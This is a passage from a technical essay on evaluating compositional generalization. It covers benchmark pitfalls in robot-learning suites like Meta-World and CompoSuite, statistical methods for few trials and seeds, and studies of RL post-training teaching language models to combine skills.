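The experiment also doesn't test compositional generalization, because Bakirtzis and colleagues held out no combination. They trained both methods on the complete tasks used for testing. The closest they came to such a test was reusing the policies for reaching and lifting a single block in other tasks and training only the remaining subtasks. Learning was much faster than training from scratch, but the final success rate was lower, partly because the hand sometimes got stuck on the second block. With some further training, the lifting policy adapted quickly to the soda can.

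The reused policies had already been trained on lifting a block. A fair count of an agent's training steps should include that earlier training if the agent learns one more task, but those steps hardly matter if it learns a hundred.

### Learning speed, final score and zero-shot success

A method can be better than another in at least three ways:

| Criterion | What researchers measure | What can distort it |
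|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | Steps of practice until the agent reaches a chosen success rate | Leaving out the earlier practice of reused skills |
| Final score | Success on practised tasks after a fixed amount of training | Reporting the best test during training instead of the last |
| Zero-shot success | Success on withheld combinations without practice | Differences in the split or in what the agent knows |

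These criteria can rank methods differently. In Bakirtzis and colleagues' experiments, reusing skills was the fastest option but had the lower final score. In CompoSuite, the multi-task and modular agents did about equally well on the 56 tasks they trained on, but the multi-task agent did better on new tasks. Only zero-shot success directly measures compositional generalization. The other two criteria still matter to anyone training a robot, and researchers need the final score to tell whether an agent that failed on new tasks had learned the parts.

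Some measures combine early learning speed with final performance. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) scores a training run by its average return over all attempts. This suits a robot that has to do useful work while it learns. But an agent can get a high average by learning quickly at the start or by performing well at the end, and the average alone doesn't show which it did.

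Learning speed is sensitive to chance if researchers record the first time an agent reaches a threshold. An agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20 attempts of a test ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$) and a 73% chance of getting at least one perfect score in ten such tests. With a test every 2,000 steps, the agent would probably seem to have mastered the task within 20,000 steps even if it had stopped improving. It would be more reliable to require the agent to reach the threshold in several tests in a row.

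Reporting the best result from several points in training also distorts the final score. *CuraEval* (2026) compares robot policies trained on all available demonstrations with policies trained on three quarters of them, selected by length. On one task, a diffusion policy's best success rate across several points in training, with 50 rollouts at each, was 76.7% with all the demonstrations and 86.7% with the selected ones. When the researchers tested the final policies with 200 rollouts, the rates were 80.5% with all the demonstrations and 79.5% with the selected ones. A second kind of policy showed the same reversal. The researchers changed the test point, the number of rollouts and the evaluation seed together, so we can't tell which mattered most.

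In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) reran several algorithms on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games with 100,000 steps of practice on each. An algorithm called CURL had appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's researchers had used a scoring procedure that reports a maximum. DER did far better than CURL's published results when it was scored the same way.

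A benchmark also needs to define success. CompoSuite counts an attempt as successful if the task is complete at any moment, so an agent that puts a plate on the shelf and then knocks it off still passes. The same attempt would fail if the benchmark checked only the final state.

### One name, two reward functions

The reward can also change while the benchmark keeps its name. Meta-World is a widely used suite of 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pushing a coffee cup. Its designers first wrote a reward function for picking up and placing an object, then adapted it to the other tasks. Later developers overwrote these rewards, now called V1, with a new set, V2. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had since compared scores from the two versions as if they came from the same benchmark.

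The V1 and V2 rewards differ greatly in scale. In the pick-and-place task, the maximum reward per step is about 1,200 in V1 and 10 in V2. V2 also keeps rewards similar in size across tasks. This helps when one network estimates the value of actions in all tasks, because training usually reduces the squared error of those estimates. If one task's rewards are 120 times as large as another's, the same relative error counts 14,400 times as much, and the network mostly learns about the task with the larger rewards. Worse, an agent could maximize some V1 rewards and still rarely complete the task.

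McLean and colleagues reran three methods that share knowledge between tasks in different ways: MOORE, PaCo and Soft Modularization. The table shows success rates in percent on MT10, a set of ten tasks on which agents both train and take the test:

| Method | Published comparison | All with V1 | All with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOORE | 88.7 (V2) | 61.4 | 83.2 |
| PaCo | 85.4 (V2) | 26.2 | 73.6 |
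| Soft Modularization | 71.8 (V1) | 71.4 | 84.9 |

In the published comparison of Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE, Soft Modularization came last, 17 points behind MOORE. When all three used the same reward, it was level with MOORE under the V2 reward and ahead under V1. Readers couldn't have corrected for the difference in rewards by adding a constant to the scores, because switching from V1 to V2 raised Soft Modularization's score by 13.5 points and PaCo's by 47.4.

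On MT50, the set of all 50 tasks, MOORE's published lead over Soft Modularization was 11.9 points. In McLean and colleagues' main comparison, the two are almost equal under V2, at 65.3% and 65.8%. But their separate replication table lists MOORE at 72.0%, so it isn't clear whether its lead disappears.

Results copied from earlier papers also caused problems. PaCo's own paper reported 71.6% on MT10, close to the 73.6% that McLean and colleagues measured, but the MOORE paper listed PaCo at 85.4%. Another method, PCGrad, had a published MT10 score of 90%. McLean and colleagues could reproduce only 70.5%, probably because the original experiments used a version of Meta-World that no longer exists.

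At least one group noticed the problem early. In an appendix, *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) explains that its baselines scored differently from those in the original Meta-World paper because the rewards had changed. The group had run the baselines itself, so its comparison was still fair. McLean and colleagues recommend the same practice and ask researchers to state which version they used. Their new release offers both V1 and V2.

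Tasks in a compositional suite can easily end up on unequal reward scales by accident. With a bonus of 10 for each completed subtask, as in Bakirtzis and colleagues' experiment, a task with four subtasks offers twice the total bonus of a task with two. An agent that trains on both may neglect the short task, and its low score there could be mistaken for a failure to recombine.

### Four successes in twenty attempts

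Suppose that an agent tries a new combination 20 times, the number of rollouts that the robot suite RoboCombine uses for each composition, and succeeds four times. Its observed success rate is 20%, but another 20 attempts would probably give a different number. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. One good method for small samples is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives as

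$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of attempts and $z$ is 1.96. With $\hat{p} = 0.2$ and $n = 20$,

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.096 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.008 + 0.0024}}{1.192} = \frac{0.296 \pm 0.200}{1.192}$$

which gives 8% to 42%. The agent may fail nearly every time, or it may succeed almost half the time. A rival with 8 successes has twice the observed rate, but its interval runs from 22% to 61%, which overlaps widely with the first. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so researchers who want to compare two agents should calculate an interval for the difference itself.

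The more familiar formula, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, is misleading when an agent fails every attempt, which is common in tests of composition. After 0 successes in 20 attempts, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if failure were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%.

The number of attempts needed depends on the size of the difference. For a test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and finds a real one 80% of the time, a common approximation is

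$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

attempts for each policy. To distinguish 50% from 90%, 17 are enough. To distinguish 60% from 70%, researchers need about 353, close to the 356 given in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot suite, recommends at least 100 attempts per task for claims about single tasks, because 10 attempts leave an uncertainty of about 30 points in each direction when the success rate is near 50%.

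Trials are easy to repeat in simulation but harder to repeat on physical robots, and many papers don't say how many physical trials they ran. Of the 113 papers on robot hands covered in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), only 70 state the number of real trials behind their main result. Sequential tests can reduce the number of trials needed by letting researchers check the results as they come in and stop when the evidence is strong enough, without the false alarms that repeated checking would otherwise cause. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends these tests to scores that give credit for partial progress.

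The formulas assume that attempts are independent, but subtasks in a chain are not, because each starts from the state the previous one left. Ten runs of five subtasks therefore provide ten independent observations, not fifty. For this reason, *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a suite in which a simulated factory robot does one job after another without a reset, recommends treating the whole run as the unit or allowing for the dependence between jobs.

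### Seeds and splits

More attempts give a more precise score for one trained policy, but they don't show how the score would change if researchers trained the agent again. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) makes this distinction by reporting three training seeds separately from the Wilson intervals for its policies.

Results differ much more between seeds in some studies than in others. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, four times on the same 200 demonstrations. The four policies started to move in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts. Their errors in predicting recorded actions differed by only about 1%, so nobody could have used those errors to pick out the bad policies before the test. In *HIVE-Bench* (2026), by contrast, the standard deviation of average success across three seeds was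 less than two points, and four methods finished in the same order every time.

Learning from reward tends to be less predictable than learning from examples. Tanaka and Mahmood ran two RL algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. When the task was to swing a pendulum upright, 30% of the runs of PPO, a popular algorithm, failed. At that rate, a researcher has a 17% chance of seeing no failures in five runs and a 34% chance in three.

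The usual summary, a mean and a standard deviation, can hide such failures. If 70 runs score 100 and 30 score 0, the mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 46. The range within one standard deviation of the mean is 24 to 116, which excludes every failed run and includes impossible scores. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles instead. Researchers with only five runs can't estimate those percentiles well, but they can plot the score of each run.

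Tests of composition have a further source of chance, the choice of split. If a designer picks the held-out combinations at random, one draw may contain mostly easy ones and another mostly hard ones. Suppose researchers use $K$ splits, train $S$ seeds on each and make $N$ attempts with each trained agent. If the three sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average score is about

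$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{split}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{KS} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{attempt}}}{KSN}$$

Suppose the standard deviation of scores is 10 points between splits, 8 between seeds and 50 between single attempts (the figure for a success rate of 50%), and each run is scored on $N = 1{,}000$ attempts. Running five seeds on one split gives a standard error of 10.6 points. Running one seed on each of five splits also takes five training runs but gives a standard error of 5.8 points. Doubling the number of attempts barely changes either figure.

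With one seed per split, though, researchers can't tell how much of the variation comes from the split. Hussing and colleagues' experiments have this problem, because a single seed determined the split, the network's starting weights and the sampling of the data. They used three seeds and argued that these were enough to show general trends, since averages over so many tasks vary little. That seems right for the training tasks, where modular IQL's success rate with the medium data had a standard deviation of 2 points, but on the test tasks it was 10. One reason may be that the 32 test tasks changed with the split, but three seeds are too few to be sure.

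Three seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points give a 95% interval of about 25 points in each direction, so modular IQL's test score of 38% could reflect a true average anywhere from 13% to 63%. Plain IQL scored 24%, so from these summary figures alone, the 14-point lead could be chance. If both methods used the same three splits, their scores on each split would be more informative, because a lead on all three would be stronger evidence than the averages provide. The published split lists let later papers make such paired comparisons.

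The number of held-out combinations matters in the same way. If an agent's success rate has a standard deviation of 30 points across combinations, its average over four of them estimates its average across all combinations with a standard error of 15 points. More attempts at the same four wouldn't reduce that error, but testing forty combinations would bring it below 5 points.

### How many runs are enough

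Agarwal and colleagues wrote their advice for researchers who can afford only three to ten runs. They had trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k and found that the median score across games, the usual summary, needed 50 to 100 runs before comparisons became reliable. Since few projects can afford that, they recommend several tools that get more out of a small number of runs:

- A stratified bootstrap gives an interval for the overall score. The researcher draws runs at random with replacement, separately for each task, calculates the overall score, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.
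- The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of all scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive than the mean to a single extreme game, and it needs fewer runs than the median.
- A performance profile shows, for every possible score, the share of runs that exceeded it.

They also ask researchers to publish the score of every run. McLean and colleagues followed much of this advice by running ten seeds and reporting interquartile means and 95% intervals.

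The interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores, needs some care in tests of composition. On one Atari game, some agents score more than 50 times as high as a person, but success rates can't exceed 100%, so there is less need to drop the extremes. Dropping them can also hide an agent's failures or successes. An agent that always solves three quarters of the held-out combinations and never solves the rest has a mean of 75% but an interquartile mean of 100%. If it always solves one quarter and never the rest, the two figures are 25% and zero. A performance profile would show both patterns.

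The stratified bootstrap also assumes that scores on different tasks are independent. That holds on Atari 100k, where researchers train a new agent for each game. In CompoSuite, each run produces one agent for all tasks, and if that agent never learns to control the Panda arm, it will do badly on all 64 Panda tasks. Resampling each task separately mixes scores from good and bad runs, which makes the confidence interval too narrow. Researchers should resample whole runs instead, and whole splits if they want the result to hold for other splits.

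Later papers recommend more runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says five runs are almost always too few to support strong claims, and even 30 may not be enough if a few runs score very differently from the rest. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) found that bootstrap intervals based on few seeds miss the true value too often. It recommends at least 100 seeds for each algorithm in each environment, which would take 20 to 50 times as much computing as usual. Agarwal and colleagues had found their intervals fairly accurate with 10 runs, but too narrow with three.

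One CompoSuite run on 224 tasks takes 2.24 billion steps, so 100 seeds would take 224 billion for a single agent on a single split. The modular agent leads the multi-task agent by 47 points on that split, a gap large enough that a few more seeds, spread over several splits, would probably establish whether it holds. A lead like modular IQL's 14 points needs many more seeds, and researchers may need a smaller suite to run that many.

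## Training on parts alone or on some combinations

Every training task in CompoSuite combines four components, so an agent practises combining them throughout training and is then tested on new combinations. A designer can instead train an agent on separate parts and test whether it can combine them at all. Researchers call both abilities compositional generalization, although in the second case the agent has never practised combining parts.

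Several groups have varied what language models are trained on, and their results show how much this choice matters, though their conclusions seem to conflict. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* attributes RL's gains on unfamiliar tasks to compositional generalization, while Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, found that RL improved separate skills but did little to improve their combination. The comparison between training methods is more informative than the scores, which are weak evidence about the strongest current systems because most of the models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 30 billion parameters.

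### Rewards from checkable answers

In RL with verifiable rewards, the policy is a language model and an attempt is a written solution to a problem. The model writes several solutions, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning.

Most of these studies use GRPO, an algorithm that judges each solution against the others for the same problem. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, write the "advantage" of solution $i$ as

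$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{v_i - \text{mean}(v)}{\text{std}(v)}$$

where $v_i$ is its reward. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

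RL can hardly begin on a composed problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, because fewer than 1% of groups of eight solutions will contain a success. A model that already solves the parts every time gains nothing from practising them. The second case is common. When Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics problems, the share of problems it solved in every attempt rose from almost zero to over half within 50 steps, and later settled at about 75%.

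### Two skills practised separately

OMEGA is a set of mathematics problems generated by 40 programs. To test composition, Sun, Hu and colleagues chose pairs of skills and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems that each need only one of the two. They held out all problems that need both.

RL helped a lot with some of the separate skills. For example, accuracy on problems about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. But the model improved by only a few points on most combined problems, and it didn't improve at all on problems that combine greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials.

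The published example for that last pair suggests one reason. In training, the model finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, or the real roots of a polynomial. In the test, it has to find the greatest common divisor of

$$x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1 = (x^2+1)(x^3-1)$$

and

$$x^4 - 3x^2 - 4 = (x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

The answer is $x^2+1$, but the only real root of the first polynomial is 1, and the real roots of the second are 2 and −2. A model that simply combined the two skills would find no common root and wrongly answer 1. To succeed, it has to look for factors that have no real roots, which the instruction to find real roots doesn't cover. A model may therefore fail because it lacks one of the component skills.

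Some parts were also still weak after training. Accuracy on pattern-matching problems rose only from 6% to 22%, so we would expect a model to fail most problems that combine pattern matching with anything else.

RL on the separate skills improved composition for some pairs, raising accuracy on the combined problems by 7.5 and 15 points in the two most successful cases. When Sun, Hu and colleagues replaced one of the two skills with a related one, the gain shrank substantially, and when they replaced both, it often disappeared or became a loss. The gains therefore seem to come from the particular skills the model practised rather than from a general improvement in mathematics.

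### Pairs of functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used simpler parts and compared several kinds of training. The parts are 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes adjacent repeats, so "tihess" becomes "tihes", and another reverses the string. Applying the first and then the second, a composition of depth 2, gives "sehit". The functions have meaningless names such as func_16, so the model can't guess what they do from their names.

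Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned all 25 functions one at a time through rejection fine-tuning. The researchers showed it each function's definition, kept only its correct solutions, and trained it on those solutions with the definitions removed. They then divided the functions into two sets, trained the model on one set, and tested it on compositions of the other. This resembles the "jump" split of SCAN, since the model was trained on the test functions only individually.

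RL on single functions brought the model to about 90% accuracy on those functions, but its accuracy stayed below 25% on compositions of two functions (depth 2) and close to zero at depth 3 and beyond. RL on pairs gave 64% at depth 2, 27% at depth 3 and about 15% at depth 4. Rejection fine-tuning on the same kind of pairs reached only 15% at depth 2 and never more than 2.6% at depth 3. So the model needed both RL and composed training problems to generalize to greater depths.

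Yuan and colleagues also used another language model to classify the errors at depth 3. Without RL on pairs, the model ignored the composition in more than half of its attempts, for instance by applying only one function, and misread the structure in over a third. After RL on pairs, it no longer ignored the composition, and most of its remaining errors were in carrying out a single function. The first stage may have caused the original problem by training the model on some 116,000 solutions that each apply one function, which could have taught it to stop after one. RL on pairs would then have removed that habit as well as teaching a skill. Adding a few unrelated multi-step problems to the first stage would show how much of the improvement came from removing the habit.

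The improvement carried over to Countdown, a different task in which the model combines given numbers into a formula that equals a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills by fine-tuning solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35%, although neither round of RL included Countdown. A model with the same string training but no basic Countdown skills failed completely.

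Yuan and colleagues take their results as evidence that RL can teach new skills. Their opponents argue that RL only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. If so, the trained model's advantage should shrink as both models get more attempts. At depth 5 it grew, from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points when any correct answer among 1,024 attempts counted as success. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because the lead can grow even when the weaker model can already solve the problem. If one model solves a problem in 0.01% of attempts and another in 0.1%, both almost always fail with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts their chances of success are about 10% and 64%.

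*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports a similar result for a model whose pretraining data was fully known and consisted of chains of simple symbol replacements. With RL, the model learned to solve held-out problems that it had rarely solved before RL, even when given many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped early on but then stalled. However, the model had already seen one step follow another in the pretraining chains.

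### Starting without composed examples

Krishnamurthy and colleagues reached a different conclusion using their arithmetic problems with relabelled symbols. In their test of composition, the answer to one problem becomes an input to the next. For example, part 1 might be to find the number that gives 5 when multiplied by 5, which is 1. Part 2 might then be to find the number that gives 1 when added to that answer, which is 0.

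Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on single problems and two-part problems, and another on single problems only. They then trained both versions with RL on problems with three to five parts and tested them on new problems of the same length. The version that had seen two-part examples improved substantially, while the other didn't improve at all, although it had learned the separate skills. They conclude that RL can extend composition but doesn't teach it from scratch, which they describe as in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

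Both versions trained on problems of the tested length during RL, so neither was tested zero-shot. The experiment measures whether a model can learn composition through practice, whereas OMEGA measures whether composition appears without practice. Failure is more surprising in this experiment than in OMEGA, because the model had a chance to learn composition.

A second result in the same paper seems to conflict with that of Yuan and colleagues, whose string model improved at depths 3 and 4 after RL on pairs. Here a model had learned to solve for an unknown number by working backwards from the result. RL on problems with two to five steps lowered its success on problems with six to nine steps from 38.9% to 25.6%, while RL on problems with six to nine steps raised it to 96.0%. The two papers' results probably differ because this model already solved nearly all the short problems before RL,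 so most groups of solutions had no failures to learn from, whereas the string model still had much to learn about pairs.

### Dependency graphs

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares training on parts with training on whole tasks, for tasks with different structures. It represents each task as a dependency graph, where each node is one use of a skill and an arrow from one node to another means that the second needs the output of the first.

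One example is a binary search tree, a structure that stores smaller numbers to the left and larger ones to the right. The model starts with an empty tree, inserts 5, 2 and 8, deletes 2 and inserts 3. Each operation needs the tree the previous one produced, so the graph is a chain of five nodes. The final tree has 5 at the top, 3 on the left and 8 on the right.

He and colleagues distinguish three levels:

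- **Level I** is a chain that repeats one skill, such as inserting one number after another. The model has to stay correct over many steps.
- **Level II** is a chain that switches between skills, such as inserting and deleting.
- **Level III** is a graph that branches and merges, so the model has to keep several results and bring them together later.

Their Level III task is to build a segment tree, which repeatedly halves a list of numbers and stores a summary of each piece. The summary includes the largest sum of neighboring numbers. For the list 2, −1, 3, −4, this is 2 in the left half and 3 in the right half, but 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 in the whole list. To find the 4, the model must add the best sum that ends at the right edge of the left half, which is 1, to the best sum that starts at the left edge of the right half, which is 3. The model may have computed the first of these sums long before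 it has to use it.

He et al. trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with RL on either atomic tasks, which consist of one operation, or compound tasks, which require the whole graph. Training used problems of size 5 to 10, and the tests went up to 30. Compound training improved performance on compound tasks at every level, and it did about as well as atomic training on atomic tasks. Atomic training brought marginal gains on compound tasks at Level I and little or none at Level II, a result that also held for two other models. At Level III, the performance of the model with atomic training soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew. The model with compound training did much better, though its performance also declined sharply.

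### Compounding errors and coverage

He and colleagues explain this asymmetry with a bound on the probability that a model fails a compound task of $T$ steps:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T \cdot \epsilon_{\text{atom}}, \qquad C_T = \max_c \frac{n_T(c)}{q(c)}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{atom}}$ is the model's average error on atomic tasks, $q(c)$ is the share of atomic training that consists of situation $c$, and $n_T(c)$ is the expected number of times $c$ occurs in $T$ steps if the model makes no mistakes. A situation is a skill together with its input, such as deleting 2 from a particular tree.

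Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of atomic tasks and each compound task has 20 steps. If each situation is as common in atomic training as in compound tasks, $C_T$ is 20, and the model fails at most 20% of the time. Now suppose one situation makes up 10% of the steps in compound tasks but only 1% of atomic training. It comes up twice per compound task on average, so $C_T$ is at least 2/0.01 = 200. The bound is then at least 200%, so it no longer limits the failure rate.

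The worst case can occur. He et al. describe a model that has to insert the numbers 1 to $T$ into a list and gets only the last one wrong. With 20 numbers, it has 95% accuracy on atomic tasks but fails every compound task. If it made errors at random at the same 5% rate, it would complete 36% of the compound tasks.

Errors don't accumulate in the opposite direction, from compound tasks to atomic ones. The first step of a compound task is an atomic task. If a mistake there always ruins the final answer, a model that completes 90% of compound tasks must get the first step right at least 90% of the time. That accuracy carries over to atomic tasks that resemble those first steps.

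The string experiment also has a coverage problem. Yuan and colleagues taught the functions on strings of 3 to 10 characters, but one function puts double angle brackets around every character, turning 10 characters into 50. The next function then receives a much longer string than any it received in the first stage. If the model makes a mistake there, it may have understood the composition but failed to apply that function to a string of unfamiliar length. Robots have the same difficulty when one skill ends in a state that is unfamiliar to the next.

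The bound shows that atomic training can fail to transfer, not that it must, and two features of He and colleagues' experiments probably made the asymmetry look larger. Both groups trained for 30 steps with 128 problems each, but a compound problem in the chain tasks contains 5 to 10 operations, so the compound group practised several times as many operations. At Level III, all the models were already near the maximum on atomic tasks, so atomic training provided almost no learning signal for GRPO, and the comparison was close to one between compound training and no training. Matching the number of operations and choosing atomic tasks that the model solves about half the time would test both explanations.

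They also found the asymmetry in a small experiment on tool use, in which a model turns a request into calls to a program. The atomic training requests need one call, and the compound requests need several, such as looking up the weather in several cities. These lookups don't depend on each other, so the result can't be due to errors passed from one call to the next. A model trained only on one-call requests may learn to stop after one call, like the string model that ignored the second function.

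### Longer chains and new patterns

Xu and colleagues used existing mathematics problems as parts and linked them in pairs. In their example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7| = 3$. The values are 5 and 2, so the sum, called X, is 7. The researchers replace the number 1 in the second problem with Y and add the sentence "Y is 6 less than X". The model must then solve the first problem before it can solve the second.

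They trained one set of models on the original problems and another on linked pairs, then tested both on chains of three:

| Model size (parameters) | RL on single problems | RL on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.27% | 69.39% |
| 8 billion | 46.42% | 73.73% |
| 14 billion | 70.09% | 80.35% |
| 30 billion | 58.49% | 78.38% |

Training on pairs helped every model. But even the models trained without pairs solved 40% to 70% of the chains, while the string model trained only on single functions solved almost none at depth 3. These models' pretraining had probably included many multi-step problems, so they had some experience of composition even when RL used only single problems.

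The table doesn't show whether training on pairs made the models better at linking problems or at solving each one. If successes were independent, the 4-billion-parameter model would need to solve each problem 74% of the time to complete 40% of the chains, and 89% to complete 69%. Testing it on the same problems one at a time would show how much of the gain came from solving individual problems more reliably.

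Xu and colleagues ran useful controls with the smallest model, but scored them on ordinary benchmarks rather than on chains of three problems. With 12,000 training problems in each case, the average score over six benchmarks was 28.1% after training on single problems and 30.3% after training on linked pairs. The average was 24.8% when the same two problems were put in one prompt without a link, and 28.0% when the model was given the first answer. The advantage of linked pairs therefore depended on the model having to work out the first answer and use it.

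Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, would call success on chains of three "length generalization", because the model repeats a familiar procedure more times. They reserve "compositional generalization" for new structures at a size the model has practised, and test the two separately on Countdown. A Countdown solver can make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, for example, by writing 8 / (3 − 8/3). Replacing the numbers with letters gives the pattern A / (B − C/D), which puzzles with different numbers can share.

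Park and colleagues first had to correct a bias in the usual way of generating puzzles. A program that builds formulas at random can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways, because the order of the numbers and the placement of the brackets don't matter, but it can produce A / (B − C/D) in only one. Programs also usually discard formulas whose value isn't a whole number from 1 to 99, which removes most multiplications and divisions. Random puzzles therefore mostly require addition and subtraction. Park and colleagues chose the formula patterns first and the numbers second, so that all patterns were about equally common.

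They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with RL on puzzles with three and four numbers. For the length test, they counted a puzzle as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was correct. Depending on the model, the share of puzzles solved was 94% to 98% with four numbers, 68% to 75% with five and 41% to 45% with six.

The composition test excluded the pattern A/B + C and all its extensions to four numbers from the smallest model's training set. The model learned to use them anyway, first the three-number pattern and then the longer ones. Before RL, it could already write such formulas but hardly ever wrote one that solved the puzzle it was given. However, the held-out patterns may not have been very new to the model, since similar ones such as A/B − C presumably stayed in the training set.

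Formulas with the same number of operations also differed in difficulty depending on their structure. Among the four-number formulas that the smallest model wrote with division as the main operation, 88% were correct when each side had two numbers, 77% when the left side had three, and 61% when the right side had three. Park and colleagues suggest that formulas with three numbers on the right are hardest because the model has to write "8 /" before it has worked out what to divide by. Two test sets of the same depth can therefore differ considerably in difficulty.

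### How much of the disagreement is real

The next table lists the main experiments by what the model had seen before the test. "None" in the fourth column means the researchers provided no composed examples, though pretraining may have included some.

| Study | Base model | Skill before RL | Composed examples seen | Depth or size tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | From pretraining, often weak | None | Two skills in one problem | Little or no gain for most pairs |
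| Yuan and colleagues, single functions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25 functions, learned singly | None | Depth 2 and 3 | Below 25%; near zero |
| Yuan and colleagues, pairs | Same | Same | Depth 2, in RL | Depth 2, 3 and 4, with other functions | 64%; 27%; about 15% |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, first version | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Single problems of 2–5 steps | 2 parts in fine-tuning, 3–5 in RL | 3–5 parts | Substantial gain |
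| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, second version | Same | Same | 3–5 parts, in RL only | 3–5 parts | No gain |
| He and colleagues, atomic | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | From pretraining | None | Size up to 30 | Little or no gain |
| He and colleagues, compound | Same | Same | Size 5–10, in RL | Size up to 30 | Clear gain |
| Xu and colleagues, single problems | Qwen3-4B-Base | From pretraining | None | Depth 3 | 40.27% |
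| Xu and colleagues, pairs | Same | Same | Depth 2, in RL | Depth 3 | 69.39% |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | From pretraining | 3 and 4 numbers, without one family of patterns | The missing family | Learned |

The fourth column explains most of the disagreement. Models that practised only parts gained little on combinations, but models that practised some combinations usually improved on others. The apparent conflict between OMEGA and the string experiment largely disappears, because when Yuan and colleagues trained on single functions, they got the same poor result as Sun, Hu and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues also suggest this explanation.

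The effect of training on some combinations is still only partly tested, because the two studies also use different kinds of combination. A string function can run to completion before the next one starts, whereas OMEGA deliberately uses problems that a model can't solve by applying one skill after the other. Neither study trained a model on some of OMEGA's combined problems and tested it on the rest. If a model trained that way succeeded, the lack of composed examples would explain the original failure; otherwise, the kind of composition would be the more likely cause.

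The fourth column also depends on what counts as a part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count a problem with five additions and multiplications as one part, whereas He and colleagues would call it a chain of five operations. The version fine-tuned with "no composition" had therefore practised chains of arithmetic, but not passing an answer from one problem to another.

The remaining disagreement is between the second version of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model and the string model. Both learned the parts by fine-tuning, without composed examples, and then received RL on composed problems, but only the string model improved. Two differences in the table could explain this, the size of the model and the depth at which RL began. The string model started with pairs, some of which it could probably already solve. If it succeeded on 10% of attempts, 81% of its groups of 16 solutions would contain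 at least one success. The arithmetic model started with three to five parts, where success was probably much rarer.

A third difference, which the table omits, is how easy the answers are to guess. The arithmetic problems have only 11 possible answers, so a model that guesses is right 9% of the time, and 53% of its groups of eight solutions will contain at least one correct guess. RL would then reinforce whatever reasoning came before that guess. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the right string is almost impossible to guess, so a reward nearly always meant that the model had applied both functions correctly.

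The decisive comparison would use one model and one kind of problem, and vary whether fine-tuning includes two-part examples and whether RL begins with two parts or with three to five. Krishnamurthy and colleagues have already run RL on three to five parts, both with and without two-part examples in fine-tuning. The most important missing run is RL on two-part problems without earlier two-part examples. If the model learns from these problems, the starting depth explains the disagreement. If it doesn't, researchers could train the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the string functions. Success would suggest that the disagreement comes from the arithmetic problems, perhaps because of guessing, and failure would suggest that it comes from the model.

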